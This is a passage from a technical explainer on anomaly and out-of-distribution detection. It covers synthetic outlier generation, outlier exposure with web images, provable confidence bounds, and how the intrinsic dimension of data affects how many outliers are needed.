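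Their remedy was to run this search during training and penalise the worst point it found each time. The AUROC then rose to 99.9% against the same kind of attack with a longer search. Each outlier is more useful than a randomly placed one because the search puts it where the network is currently wrong. But the search is not guaranteed to find every such place. The training also did not improve detection of outliers close to the normal data. When the outliers came from CIFAR-100, a set of similar photographs in other classes, the AUROC was 85.2%, compared with 85.6% for an ordinary network.

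### A region closed by construction

Hein and colleagues also proved that a radial basis function network, whose scores depend on distances to the training examples, becomes undecided far from all of them. Meinke and Hein gave ordinary networks the same property by combining them with two density models, p_in for normal data and p_out for outliers. With equal weight on the two, the probability of a class is

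P(class | x) = (P_net(class | x) · p_in(x) + p_out(x)/M) / (p_in(x) + p_out(x))

where P_net is the network's own prediction and M is the number of classes. Where p_in is much larger, the formula returns the network's prediction. Where p_out is much larger, it returns 1/M for every class, however confident the network is.

Each density model is a mixture of 100 Gaussians, and the method keeps every Gaussian for outliers at least twice as wide as the widest one for normal data. The Gaussians for normal data therefore fade faster with distance, so p_in/p_out approaches zero in every direction. Meinke and Hein proved that the confidence then approaches 1/M and, for any chosen margin, calculated a distance beyond which it stays within that margin of 1/M. Any confidence threshold above 1/M therefore gives a bounded accepted region.

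In the 100-dimensional example, suppose p_in matches the normal data and p_out is a single Gaussian with the same centre and twice the width. The two densities are equal at a squared radius of 185, which is just beyond the outermost of 10,000 normal points (about 160) and well inside the fault that doubles every coordinate (400). This boundary closes the region in every direction without using any outliers. The developer's assumptions still determine the region's size, because an outlier model three times as wide as the normal data would move the boundary to 247.

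The formula limits confidence throughout a region, so Meinke and Hein could calculate a ball around each of 200 noise images where their own model stays almost undecided. They then searched each ball for a point where other detectors were more confident than on a typical normal image. For Lee and colleagues' method, they found such a point in every ball with the CIFAR-10 classifier and in none with the house-number classifier. Every method without a guarantee failed on at least one of the five datasets.

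The guarantee covers only points far from the data, as measured by the two density models. Near the data, where p_in dominates, the result depends on the network. With CIFAR-100 images as outliers for a CIFAR-10 classifier, the method had an AUROC of 94.2%, compared with 95.3% for outlier exposure, which has no guarantee. Both methods were trained on a large collection of web images, which probably accounts for most of their lead over the ordinary classifier's 87.3%.

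### Outliers in feature space

*VOS* (virtual outlier synthesis; Du, Wang and colleagues, 2022) generates outliers among a network's features instead of making images. Features are the numbers the network computes in its last layer before the class scores, and there are far fewer of them than pixels. VOS models the features of each class as a Gaussian with an estimated mean and covariance, draws 10,000 points from it and keeps the least likely one as an outlier. In the 100-dimensional example, that point would have a squared radius of about 160, making it only about 26% farther from the centre than a typical normal point, which is close enough to provide a strong training signal.

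Each such outlier still marks just one direction, but the form of the detector reduces the number of directions that matter. Each class score in VOS is a weighted sum of the features, and the detector combines these scores into a single number, the energy. With ten classes and 100 features, the energy depends on at most ten combinations of features, and outliers can determine a boundary in ten dimensions far more easily than in 100. But the features can then change by any amount in at least 90 independent directions without affecting the energy, so the accepted region extends without limit in those directions.

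Du and colleagues trained detectors on CIFAR-10 and averaged their results over six outlier datasets. The two figures in each cell are for the WideResNet and DenseNet architectures.

| Detector | Outliers missed at 95% acceptance | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Energy, no training outliers | 33.0% / 27.4% | 91.9% / 94.5% |
| Lee and colleagues' generator | 37.3% / 83.7% | 89.6% / 54.1% |
| VOS | 24.9% / 22.5% | 94.1% / 95.3% |

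VOS improved modestly on the plain energy score, while the GAN performed close to chance on one of the architectures. Du and colleagues also compared several sources of outliers within the same object detection system. VOS had an AUROC of 88.7%, plain Gaussian noise in feature space had 86.0%, and Gaussian noise added to the features of normal objects had only 68.0%. Outliers can therefore be too close to the normal data as well as too far from it, probably because outliers that fall among normal data train the detector to reject normal data.

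Real features need not be Gaussian, and *Non-Parametric Outlier Synthesis* (Tao, Du and colleagues, 2023) does not assume that they are. Its method, NPOS, finds the training examples farthest from their neighbours in feature space and treats them as the edge of the normal data. It adds random noise to each, producing several candidates, and keeps the candidate farthest from the training data. It therefore starts only from places where the training set already has isolated examples. *OVOR* (2024) points out that NPOS can still produce outliers that lie among the training examples.

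Tao and colleagues started from CLIP, a network already trained to match images with captions. With 100 classes of ImageNet photographs as normal data, NPOS missed 5.8% of outliers while accepting 95% of normal images, and VOS missed 19.2%. Much of this difference comes from the features, because NPOS also uses a training loss that draws each class into a tight cluster. Without that loss, NPOS missed 17.9%, and with it, VOS missed 15.1%. So NPOS's placement of outliers helped substantially only when the classes were compact.

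With all 1,000 ImageNet classes, NPOS's advantage nearly disappeared. It missed 37.9% of outliers, compared with 41.3% for VOS with the same loss, and both had an AUROC of 91.2%. NPOS was much better on photographs of plants and on textures, but worse on both datasets of scenes. Neither method is closer to the relevant boundary everywhere, because different outliers cross it in different places.

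These methods all assume that an outlier will have unusual features, and like uniform outliers they can't expose one whose features look normal.

### Hidden outliers

Cribeiro-Ramallo and colleagues instead use disagreement between detectors to find the boundary. An observation can look ordinary when all its features are considered together but unusual when only a few are, or the other way round. They call a point a hidden outlier if a detector that uses all the features disagrees about it with a group of detectors that use subsets of them. Distant points are rarely hidden, because both kinds of detector classify them as outliers.

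Their method, BISECT, starts at a normal example and moves in a random direction until the full detector rejects the point. It divides this line into five parts and picks one in which the full detector's decision changes. It then repeatedly halves that part, each time keeping the half with one end that both detectors accept and one that both reject, until it finds a point that only one of them accepts. Cribeiro-Ramallo and colleagues proved that such a point exists on the line as long as the two boundaries don't cross it at the same place. The search takes only a few steps per outlier. An earlier method, which tests random points around the normal examples, also finds hidden outliers, but it took a median of 73 seconds to find 500, compared with 20 for BISECT.

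They tested the method on 12 datasets with 5 to 259 features, using as many synthetic outliers as normal training points. A random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, learned to separate the two groups. The full detector that guided the search was the local outlier factor (LOF), which compares the density around a point with the density around its neighbours. The table gives median AUROCs for five of the datasets.

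| Dataset | Features | LOF alone | Forest with uniform outliers | Forest with hidden outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilt | 5 | 55.6% | 52.0% | 97.5% |
| Pima | 8 | 69.5% | 52.3% | 57.9% |
| Annthyroid | 21 | 76.7% | 51.4% | 92.4% |
| Ionosphere | 32 | 94.6% | 95.0% | 92.7% |
| Arrhythmia | 259 | 72.7% | 71.9% | 75.6% |

Hidden outliers beat uniform ones on nine of the 12 datasets and tied on one. The largest gains were on datasets with 5 and 21 features, so good placement matters even in low dimensions. On Pima, the forest did much worse than the detector that guided the placement of its outliers.

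Bisection finds the right distance along each line, but the line's direction is still random. Arrhythmia has about 195 normal training points, so the method searched about 195 lines in a 259-dimensional space, fewer than one per feature. A random direction in this space also changes every feature slightly, while a real fault may change one feature a great deal. The forest classifier can partly make up for this weakness in the outliers because its trees split the data on one feature at a time.

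BISECT also depends on LOF to locate the boundary, just as VOS depends on its Gaussians and Lee and colleagues' generator depends on a classifier's confidence. Any method that places outliers near the boundary needs an estimate of where it is. If that estimate is wrong in some direction, the synthetic outliers will be misplaced there too, and testing on more outliers from the same generator won't reveal the error.

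## Why can a few hundred real images do what random noise cannot?

Developers can use real data of other kinds as outliers instead of estimating where the boundary is. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) proposed this practice, called outlier exposure, for image and text detectors. The outliers used in training need not resemble those the detector is later given, and Hendrycks and colleagues kept the two sets separate in their tests.

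### The loss

For a classifier with k classes, outlier exposure minimises

average of −log f_y(x) over normal inputs + λ · average of H(x′) over auxiliary outliers

Here f_y(x) is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class y, and H(x′) is the average of −log f_c(x′) over all k classes c. With ten classes, H has its lowest possible value, about 2.3, when every class gets 10%. It rises to about 6.1 when one class gets 99% and the others share the rest equally. The constant λ was 0.5 for images and 1 for text. After training, the detector flags any input whose highest class probability is low.

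H equals log k plus the KL divergence between a uniform prediction and the classifier's prediction. Since log k is constant, minimizing H is equivalent to minimizing the penalty that Lee and colleagues applied to their generated boundary samples, and only the source of the outliers differs.

Hendrycks and colleagues tested each classifier on several kinds of outlier that were absent from training. The table gives average AUROCs.

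| Normal data | Auxiliary outliers | Without exposure | With exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Web images | 89.3% | 97.8% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | Web images | 73.1% | 87.9% |
| Tiny ImageNet photographs | Other ImageNet classes | 64.9% | 92.2% |
| Newsgroup posts | Wikipedia sentences | 82.7% | 97.7% |
| Film reviews | Wikipedia sentences | 61.6% | 89.3% |

The benefit extended to outliers unlike any in training. A classifier for house numbers, trained with ordinary photographs as example outliers, became better at detecting icons such as emojis. With the threshold set to catch 95% of the icons, the share of house numbers it wrongly flagged fell from 11.4% to 0.3%.

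Artificial outliers did not work as well as real images. When Hendrycks and colleagues added noise to images and used the results as outliers, the classifier quickly learned to recognise the noise and got no better at detecting new outliers. They also retested Lee and colleagues' generator, using the same settings for all test outliers. On CIFAR-10, the generator raised the AUROC from 88.1% to 89.6%, and training the same network further on web images raised it to 97.2%.

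Real photographs are probably more useful than noise because they are harder to distinguish from normal images. A network can recognize a noisy image by its grain alone, without learning anything about what the image shows. A web photograph has edges, textures and lighting much like those of a normal photograph, so the network has to find other differences, and those are more likely to separate normal images from new outliers too.

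### One normal class and a plain classifier

*Exposing Outlier Exposure* (Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues, 2022) examined how much of this success depends on a special method or a large supply of outliers. It extended *Rethinking Assumptions in Deep Anomaly Detection*, a workshop paper by largely the same group. In both papers, one class of a dataset, such as ships, is treated as normal. The detector trains on ships and random web images, and is then tested on how well it separates new ships from the dataset's other classes, such as cats and lorries. The group removed the test classes from the web images, repeated the experiment with each class as the normal one, and averaged the AUROCs.

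They compared two detectors trained on the same images. One is a plain classifier with two classes, "normal" and "outlier". The other, a hypersphere classifier, computes a list of features φ(x) for each image and sets

P(normal | x) = exp(−‖φ(x)‖²)

so it accepts only images whose features lie inside a ball around zero. The plain classifier accepts everything on one side of a flat surface in feature space, however far away. Anyone who expects a detector to need a closed boundary should expect the hypersphere classifier to do better.

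| Normal class taken from | Best listed detector without outliers | Hypersphere classifier | Plain classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.3% | 95.9% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet-30 (30 kinds of object) | 91.6% | 97.3% | 97.7% |
| CUB (200 kinds of bird) | 59.0% | 83.2% | 84.1% |
| DTD (47 textures) | 56.8% | 72.7% | 73.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 86.3% | 87.3% | 86.4% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 97.6% | 98.2% | 98.4% |

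The plain classifier did at least as well on every dataset except clothing. Its scores on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-30 were records for networks trained from scratch, although the same paper reported higher scores with pretrained features. The comparison is weak for birds and textures, because the first column contains only one older detector for them.

Liznerski and colleagues then tried fewer outliers. On ImageNet-30, about 256 random outliers were enough for the plain classifier to beat the previous best score of 91.6%. The workshop paper had reported beating the best score with 64, but that score was then only 85.7%. The hypersphere classifier did better with very few outliers, but the plain classifier overtook it at about 8 on CIFAR-10 and about 32 on ImageNet-30 and the birds.

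These counts are of distinct photographs, not training examples. Every training batch contained 128 outliers (30 for the birds), so training reused each photograph in a small set many times, usually with random crops, mirroring, colour changes and added noise. A few hundred photographs therefore produced many thousands of different training images, though all showed the same few hundred scenes.

### What one image can do

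In the most extreme test, the hypersphere classifier trained with only one outlier image at a time. With the best image for each normal class, it reached an average AUROC of 79.3% on ten ImageNet classes. A closely related detector trained without outliers averaged about 60% on the same classes. The best single image was about as useful as 32 randomly chosen ones.

The search for these images used the test data. For each normal class, Liznerski and colleagues started with 64 random candidates, trained a network on each, measured its AUROC on the test images, and created new candidates from the best ones for 50 rounds. Developers have no test outliers to guide such a search, so although the 79.3% result shows that a very informative image exists, it doesn't show that they could find one in practice.

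A badly chosen image could make the plain classifier worse than chance. Its AUROC on the ten ImageNet classes was 75.5% with the best single outlier and 26.3% with the worst. A score that far below 50% means that the detector usually ranked real outliers as more normal than normal images. It had presumably learned to separate the normal class from that one outlier by a difference that made most other classes look more normal than the normal class itself. The hypersphere classifier was less sensitive to the choice of image, with an AUROC of 43.3% for its worst image on CIFAR-10.

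### Does this refute the covering argument?

Liznerski and colleagues accept the covering argument for noise but argue that it does not apply to deep detectors trained on natural images. Their results support this view for the outliers they tested.

The 256 outlier photographs were enough because the test outliers were also photographs, and natural photographs make up a minute part of all possible images. They do not cover the whole space, which has 3,072 dimensions even for small colour images. The detector only had to separate ships from other photographed things, and the tests did not measure how it handled images that were not photographs.

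For that narrower task, the number of pixels need not matter. Suppose a detector accepts 5% of all web photographs. The chance that it rejects all 256 photographs in a random sample is 0.95^256, or about 2 in a million, whether each photograph has a thousand pixels or a million. The sample will therefore almost always include at least one photograph that the detector wrongly accepts.

This calculation applies to a detector chosen before anyone looks at the 256 photographs. Training chooses among many detectors, some of which might fit the photographs by luck. By the same reasoning as for a fixed list of boundaries, 256 outliers keep the risk of such luck below 1% for a list of only about 5,000 detectors, and a neural network can produce vastly more. The rest of the success must come from the kinds of difference that networks tend to learn and how much they learn from each photograph.

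Good results on photographs are also weak evidence of how a detector will handle the worst inputs elsewhere in the space. Hendrycks and colleagues found that exposure to web images helped a CIFAR-10 classifier detect Gaussian noise. At a threshold that caught 95% of the noise images, exposure cut the share of normal images wrongly flagged from 14.4% to 0.7%. But typical noise images are an easier test than the worst-case images Meinke and Hein searched for. In their search, every method without a guarantee failed on at least one dataset.

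### Cues at many scales

*Rethinking Assumptions in Deep Anomaly Detection* proposes that a few hundred natural images are enough because each contains information at many spatial scales. A photograph of a forest has an overall colour and layout, medium-sized shapes such as trunks, and fine textures such as bark. Each can show the network something that ships lack, so one photograph acts as several examples of abnormality.

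To test this, the group trained detectors on ImageNet with 64 outliers and blurred the outliers by increasing amounts, which removes fine detail first. Even slight blurring sharply reduced the AUROC, both on ImageNet and on CIFAR-10 with 128 outliers. On handwritten digits, which have little structure at different scales, the hypersphere classifier kept a good AUROC at every level of blur.

The steep fall fits the explanation, but it could have another cause. Only the outliers were blurred, so the network could separate them from normal images by their blur, just as the network in the experiment by Hendrycks and colleagues learned to recognise added noise. A detector that relies on blur will miss anomalies that aren't blurred, such as a sharp photograph of a cat.

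A later experiment by Liznerski and colleagues removes this shortcut by filtering all images the same way, normal and abnormal, in training and in testing. They repeated the search for the best single outlier with either only coarse structure or only fine detail left in the images. On CIFAR-10, the filter that left coarse structure kept only 16 of an image's 1,024 spatial frequencies.

| What the images contain | CIFAR-10, hypersphere | CIFAR-10, plain | ImageNet, hypersphere | ImageNet, plain |
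|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 77.7% | 69.9% | 79.3% | 75.5% |
| Only coarse structure | 77.5% | 68.5% | 77.2% | 73.8% |
| Only fine detail | 68.8% | 66.4% | 75.0% | 77.3% |

One outlier remained useful with either kind of information, so photographs carry cues at more than one scale. But removing the fine detail from every image lowered performance by at most about two points. The shortcut therefore probably caused much of the fall in the blurring test, although the two experiments are not directly comparable because one used 64 random outliers and the other a single outlier picked by search.

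An image also contains several cues side by side. In *BackMix*, Wang, Mu and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on twelve kinds of object, each cut out of its photograph and pasted onto an unrelated background. They used no auxiliary outliers, but they argue that an unrelated background serves as one, because the network averages its features over the whole picture. The AUROC for six unknown kinds of object rose only from 67.2% to 69.5%, but for photographs from iNaturalist, a dataset with little in common with the known classes, it rose from 74.9% to 85.6%. Accuracy on the known objects fell from 80.1% to 76.4%.

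### Where web images stop helping

The results so far depend on a compact normal class. Liznerski and colleagues also reversed the test, treating all classes but one as normal and the remaining class as anomalous. The detectors then needed more auxiliary outliers to do well. A detector for ships can reject nearly everything that isn't a ship, but one that accepts nine of the ten CIFAR-10 classes has to find the tenth among many kinds of normal image.

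The one-class results also don't carry over to greyscale images of digits and clothing. On these, the plain classifier needed a large number of outliers to compete, while the hypersphere classifier did about as well with one outlier as with thousands. The older intuition that a detector needs a closed boundary seems to hold for these images.

Training against web images fails most clearly on factory defects. On the product photographs of MVTec-AD, a huge set of web images gave an AUROC of about 66% for the plain classifier and 70% for the hypersphere classifier, while a specialised method reached about 99%. Changing the number of web images made hardly any difference. A network can distinguish a screw from a cat or a lorry without using any detail of the thread, so it learns nothing about damaged threads from these outliers. Like uniform outliers, they are correctly labelled but easy to reject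 and too far from the boundary between intact and defective products.

Developers therefore make more relevant outliers for such tasks. *RODEO* (2025) generates them from normal images and negative adjectives, for both brain scans and factory products. In *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (2026), Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues used an image generator to paint unusual objects, such as animals and household items, into street scenes. They checked each object with a second model, because the generator sometimes painted nothing or another car. They then trained an object detector on 10,702 scenes containing 15,604 of these outliers.

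On real photographs of obstacles on roads, the detector found 85.2% of the obstacles. The same kind of detector found 25.5% without outliers and 2.9% with VOS, which generates outliers in a network's feature space. The comparison puts VOS at a disadvantage because it only relabels objects the detector has already located, and the detector located few of the obstacles. Ilyas and colleagues found that accurate labels and outlines for the painted objects mattered more than their number or what they depicted.

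Outlier exposure can also make a classifier too cautious. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) reports that exposure improved detection for most datasets with new classes, but not for handwritten digits. When only the appearance of the images changed and not their classes, exposure lowered the classifier's accuracy by more than 10%. The paper attributes this drop to training the network to be uncertain about a large set of inputs, some of which it would otherwise have classified correctly.

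### How many outliers, and how varied?

Both early studies found that the number of photographs matters less than one might expect. Hendrycks and colleagues had 80 million web images available but often used only about 1% of them, and got almost the same results with a set of 50,000.

The variety of outliers had a clearer effect. A CIFAR-10 classifier trained against outliers from 10 CIFAR-100 classes reached an AUPR of 78.5%. This rose to 85.1% with 30 classes and 85.3% with 50, and further classes added almost nothing. In the main experiments, the AUPR was 59.2% without outliers and 90.5% with web images as outliers.

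Liznerski and colleagues also found that more outlier classes helped, but a single one already worked fairly well. A network trained to tell cars from beavers was competitive at detecting things that aren't cars, even with no beavers in the test. The two findings are compatible because this detector had to accept only one class as normal, while the other had to accept ten.

Yao, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection with Diversification (Provably)*, give a theoretical reason for the value of variety. They bound a detector's error in use by a sum of several terms. Most of them depend on the training error, the sample size and the complexity of the network. The remaining one, the distribution-shift error, works as follows:

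1. Take every detector that makes the fewest possible errors on normal data and the auxiliary source.
2. Compare each with the best detector for the inputs that will occur in use.
3. The term is the disagreement of the worst one.

This term can be large. In the 100-dimensional Gaussian example, the detector that ignores half the coordinates is almost perfect on uniform outliers but misses any fault confined to the ignored half. More outliers from the same source don't change the term, because it depends on the source, not the sample. Outliers of a new kind can rule out some of the detectors in step 1, so the worst remaining one can't be worse than before.

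The theorem is weaker than the paper's title implies. It shows that variety doesn't raise the upper bound, but variety may not lower it either, and a smaller upper bound need not mean fewer errors in practice. The theorem also assumes that a detector ideal for the wider source is ideal for the narrower one, and it doesn't establish how many kinds of outlier are enough.

Experiments by Yao and colleagues support the conclusion more directly. They used CIFAR-100 as normal data and took outliers from 1,000 ImageNet classes. Using fewer images per class hardly changed the results, but using fewer classes, with the number of images fixed at a tenth of the full set, made them clearly worse.

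Blending pairs of outlier images also added variety. With the threshold set to accept 95% of normal images, the detector missed 16.3% of test outliers without blending and 12.6% with it. It missed 8.5% when the blend favoured whichever image the network still rated as more normal. When Gaussian noise was added to the outliers instead of blending them, it missed 19.9%. The added variety therefore helped only when it changed the content of the outliers.

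Newer results in other fields show that the number of examples still matters in some tasks. In *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026), the AUROC of a detector for a program that summarises news articles kept rising as the number of auxiliary web texts increased from zero to 10,000. In *AnomalyVFM* (2026), a detector of factory defects trained on generated images improved steadily as the number of images grew, up to the 10,000 used, and as the images showed more types of object. With 20 types, it did about as well as when it was trained on the 15 kinds of product in MVTec-AD.

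Even a wide range of outliers is not always enough when the normal data are also varied. *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) used 100 ImageNet classes as normal data and 800 others as auxiliary outliers. Standard outlier exposure reached an AUROC of 85.8%, well below the 97.7% for a single normal class with web images, although the test outliers also differed. So no fixed number of outliers, whether 256 or 50,000, is enough for every task.

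### Are outliers close to the normal data better?

Lee and colleagues held that the most useful outliers lie just outside the normal data. When Liznerski and colleagues searched for the best and worst single outlier images, they found signs of the opposite. Images with colours similar to the normal class's were more often among the worst. When ships were the normal class, the best outliers for the hypersphere classifier were brownish outdoor photographs, which look quite unlike ships on blue water.

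They limit this finding to cases with little outlier data, and they reached it by looking at a small number of images. Lee and colleagues also used "near" differently, to mean images about which a classifier is uncertain, while the worst images here were near in colour. If the only outlier has the same colours as the normal class, the network has to rely on some other difference, which may be peculiar to that image. With thousands of near outliers, such peculiarities should largely cancel out.

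When Hendrycks and colleagues processed the outliers in their text experiments to look more like the normal texts, detection improved considerably, because the network could no longer rely on superficial differences. In an image experiment, they gave more weight to the outliers that were hardest for the network. This improved detection of the hardest test outliers but made detection of noise slightly worse.

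Near outliers may be difficult partly because of their labels. Outlier exposure trains the network to give a photograph of a wolf the same probability of being a dog as of being an aeroplane, which may also lower its confidence in real dogs. *AOE* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, labelling outliers with equal probabilities shrinks the confidence gap between normal data and outliers more than labelling them with a softened version of the network's own prediction. Its method therefore adapts the label to each outlier.

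The benefit of exposure also depends on the kind of outlier the detector will meet. Yao and colleagues trained a classifier on 200 ImageNet classes and used the other 800, which are close to the normal data in style and content, as auxiliary outliers. Exposure raised the AUROC from 82.8% to 86.9% for test outliers similar to the normal classes, but only from 88.8% to 90.5% for very different ones. The share of very different outliers missed when the detector accepted 95% of normal images stayed at about 55%. Blending the auxiliary outliers cut that share to 48.6% and kept most of the gain on the similar test outliers.

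## Does it help that real data vary in far fewer dimensions?

Natural photographs make up a tiny fraction of all possible images. The manifold hypothesis holds that most high-dimensional data, such as images, text and sensor readings, lie on or near a surface, called a manifold, whose intrinsic dimension m is much smaller than the ambient dimension d. If so, using d to estimate how many outliers are needed for coverage may seem far too pessimistic.

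### Measuring the intrinsic dimension

Most estimates of m rely on how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. On a surface of dimension m, the number of data points within a distance r of a given point grows like r^m, as long as their density is roughly constant nearby. Doubling the number of neighbours therefore means multiplying the radius by 2^(1/m), an increase of 41% for m = 2, 3.5% for m = 20 and 0.7% for m = 100.

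Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021) applied this method to well-known image collections in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*. They estimated that ImageNet photographs, with 150,528 pixel values each, vary in 26 to 43 dimensions, depending on how many neighbours the calculation used. To check the method, they had a network generate dog pictures from ten random numbers each, so the true dimension was at most ten. The estimates were close to ten.

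The neighbour method does worse when the true dimension is higher. In *Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold*, Stanczuk, Deveney and colleagues (2022) drew two sets of simple images, one of squares and one of blurred blobs, with exactly 100 degrees of freedom. The neighbour method gave estimates of only 34 to 40. Stanczuk and colleagues instead used a diffusion model, which is a network that learns to remove noise from data. Close to the surface, an ideal model's correction to a noisy image points straight back to the surface. They added noise to the same image thousands of times and counted how many independent directions the corrections spanned. That number is d − m, which gives m. The diffusion method gave estimates of 100 and 98 for the two sets.

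*Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle* (Huang, Chen and Chung, 2026) combines the distances between neighbours with the angles between them, and corrects both by comparing them with simulated data of known dimension. The table shows how much the approaches differ. The ranges cover different settings, digits or classes.

| Images | Ambient dimension | Pope and colleagues | Huang and colleagues | Stanczuk and colleagues |
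|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 784 | 7–13 | 14–20 (two digits) | 66–152 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 3,072 | 13–26 | 16–34 (birds and cats) | – |
| ImageNet photographs | 150,528 | 26–43 | 21–59 (koalas and butterflies) | – |

Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric View of Data Complexity*, also used a diffusion model and got an average of about 130 for MNIST, but their estimates for images depended strongly on the network's architecture. Preprocessing also affected the results of Huang and colleagues, who saw one estimate rise from 25 to 72 when they evened out the contrast of the koala photographs. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) compared eight methods on pictures of a sculpted face in which only the camera position (two numbers) and the lighting (one number) changed. The true dimension was therefore three, but the estimates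 ran from 3.5 to 25.7.

All of these estimates for photographs are far below the number of pixel values, which supports the hypothesis. But they imply very different sample sizes. Covering an m-dimensional ball to within half its radius takes at least 2^m points. That is 8,192 points for m = 13 and more than 10^45 for m = 152, compared with the 60,000 training images in MNIST.

Estimates for language models are also low. Mabrok (2026), in *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, estimated that the internal representations of six small models occupy only 1–3% of the available dimensions. *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (2026) reports that the representations of larger models have more than 3,500 coordinates but an estimated intrinsic dimension that is always orders of magnitude lower.

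However, *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) showed that such figures do not track the true dimension. The layers of most networks can stretch distances by no more than a fixed factor, so they cannot raise the dimension of the data. Yet the estimates typically rise through the early layers. Schulte and Rügamer found that near and far neighbours move apart by similar amounts there. This pushes the ratio of their distances towards 1, which makes the estimators return a higher dimension.

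The estimated dimension also depends on the choice of text. In *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026) found that nouns had a higher estimated dimension than prepositions in the model Qwen3-8B. But prepositions had the higher estimate when they used 25 different words of each kind, with 400 examples per word.

For sensor data, the hypothesis is most plausible when each observation is a whole curve, such as a day of temperature readings. Herrmann, Pfisterer and Scheipl (2022) argue in *A geometric framework for outlier detection in high-dimensional data* that a few modes of variation often describe most of the information in such curves.

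### What the surface changes

Suppose the normal data lie near a surface of dimension m = 20 in a space of dimension d = 1,000. Covering a ball in the full space to within half its radius takes at least 2^1,000 points, or about 10^301. Covering a 20-dimensional ball to the same precision takes between about a million and 10^14 points. That is still a lot, but the number depends on m rather than d.

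Pope and colleagues tested this with generated pictures of two dog breeds. When they increased the number of random inputs to the generator from 16 to 128, a classifier needed more training pictures to reach the same accuracy. Enlarging the pictures from 16 to 256 pixels a side had little effect on the number needed. *Diffusion Model for Manifold Data* (2026) supports the same pattern in theory for generative models. It derives learning rates for diffusion models that depend on the surface's intrinsic dimension and curvature.

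These results are about inputs on the surface. The same generator produced the pictures of both breeds, so the classifier never had to reject a picture off the surface. The same is largely true of the outlier exposure tests, which mostly used photographs.

An outlier can leave the surface in any direction within the d − m = 980 dimensions perpendicular to it. Having an outlier within 60° of every such direction from a single point on the surface takes at least e^(980/8) outliers, or more than 10^53, by Keith Ball's bound. Without any surface, the bound for 1,000 dimensions was e^(1,000/8), so the low intrinsic dimension reduces it only about twelvefold.

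### One number instead of a cover

A detector that measures an input's distance from the surface doesn't need any of these outliers. The distance is a single number that weights all 980 directions equally, and normal data are enough to set its threshold.

Suppose the surface is flat and the normal data scatter around it with a standard deviation of 0.01 in each perpendicular direction. The scatter adds up over 980 directions, so a typical normal point is 0.01 · √980, or about 0.31, from the surface, and 99% of normal points are within 0.33. A developer can estimate this threshold from a thousand held-out normal points. A fault that moves a point by 0.2 in any perpendicular direction raises its distance to about 0.37, so the detector almost always catches it, even in a direction where nobody has recorded an outlier.

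The detector does not need outliers that cover the space because its developer has built in the assumption that leaving the surface in any direction is abnormal. More samples could not have removed this need. The classifier that Vernekar and colleagues trained on small steps off the surface had to infer this assumption from examples. If the assumption is wrong, the detector raises false alarms. For example, a new lamp in a factory may move every photograph off the old surface even though the products are undamaged.

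Adding up all the directions also makes the detector less sensitive to small faults. A shift of 0.05 in one direction is five times the usual scatter there, but it raises the typical distance only from 0.313 to 0.317. The detector misses about 96% of such faults.

The detector also has to locate the surface. If the surface is flat and the data contain no noise, 21 normal points are enough to determine it, provided they don't all lie in a flat surface of lower dimension. Curved surfaces are much harder to learn. Pope and colleagues cite a theoretical result that the number of samples needed grows exponentially with m but does not depend on d. Measuring distance from the surface therefore keeps the number of points needed from growing exponentially with d − m, but that number can still grow exponentially with m.

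According to a textbook by Charu Aggarwal, virtually all detection algorithms model the normal patterns in the data and score deviations from them, so "the data model is everything" (quoted in Olteanu, Rossi and Yger, 2023, *Meta-survey on outlier and anomaly detection*).

For curved surfaces, developers often use an autoencoder and take its reconstruction error as the distance. They have to choose how many numbers it compresses each input to. If they choose too few, the network reconstructs normal inputs so badly that their errors are hard to tell from those of outliers, but with too many it may reconstruct outliers well too. Stanczuk and colleagues found that the reconstruction error for MNIST was still falling steeply at 13 or 14 numbers, the dimension suggested by the neighbour method, and levelled off only near their own, much higher estimate. A detector built on the low estimate would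 therefore have large errors even on ordinary digits.

### What a projection throws away

Many detectors instead keep an input's position along the surface and discard its distance from the surface. Tax and Duin did this with principal component analysis before generating outliers in 12 dimensions.

Sipple's thermostat example shows how reducing the number of dimensions can lose information. In normal operation, the room temperature and the setting are nearly equal, so these readings lie close to a line in the plane. Projecting a reading onto this line keeps only the average of the two temperatures and discards their difference.

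| Reading | Room | Setting | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 21 °C | 21 °C | 21 °C | 0 °C |
| Heating has failed | 18 °C | 24 °C | 21 °C | 6 °C |
| Room and setting both far too high | 40 °C | 40 °C | 40 °C | 0 °C |

After the projection, the reading from the failed heating and the normal reading are both 21. Any detector that receives only this number must give them the same score. Training on examples of failed heating would not help, because they would have the same values as normal readings but the opposite label.

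The projection loses this outlier because it keeps the direction in which normal data vary most. An outlier of a given size stands out most where normal data vary least, and the projection discards those directions. In the example with 1,000 dimensions, projecting onto the surface would hide every fault perpendicular to it, however large.

The gap alone isn't enough either, because it misses the third reading, which lies on the line but far beyond the normal data. Herrmann and colleagues similarly distinguish structural outliers, which come from a different process and lie off the surface of normal data, from distributional outliers, which lie on the surface but at its edge.

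A detector can catch both kinds if it uses an input's position along the surface as well as its distance from it. With m = 20, that makes 21 numbers instead of 1,000. A developer could then train a classifier against uniform outliers in 21 dimensions, and Tax and Duin judged this feasible up to about 30. The reduction discards the direction in which an input left the surface, but that doesn't matter if every such direction is abnormal.

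### Learning which features to use

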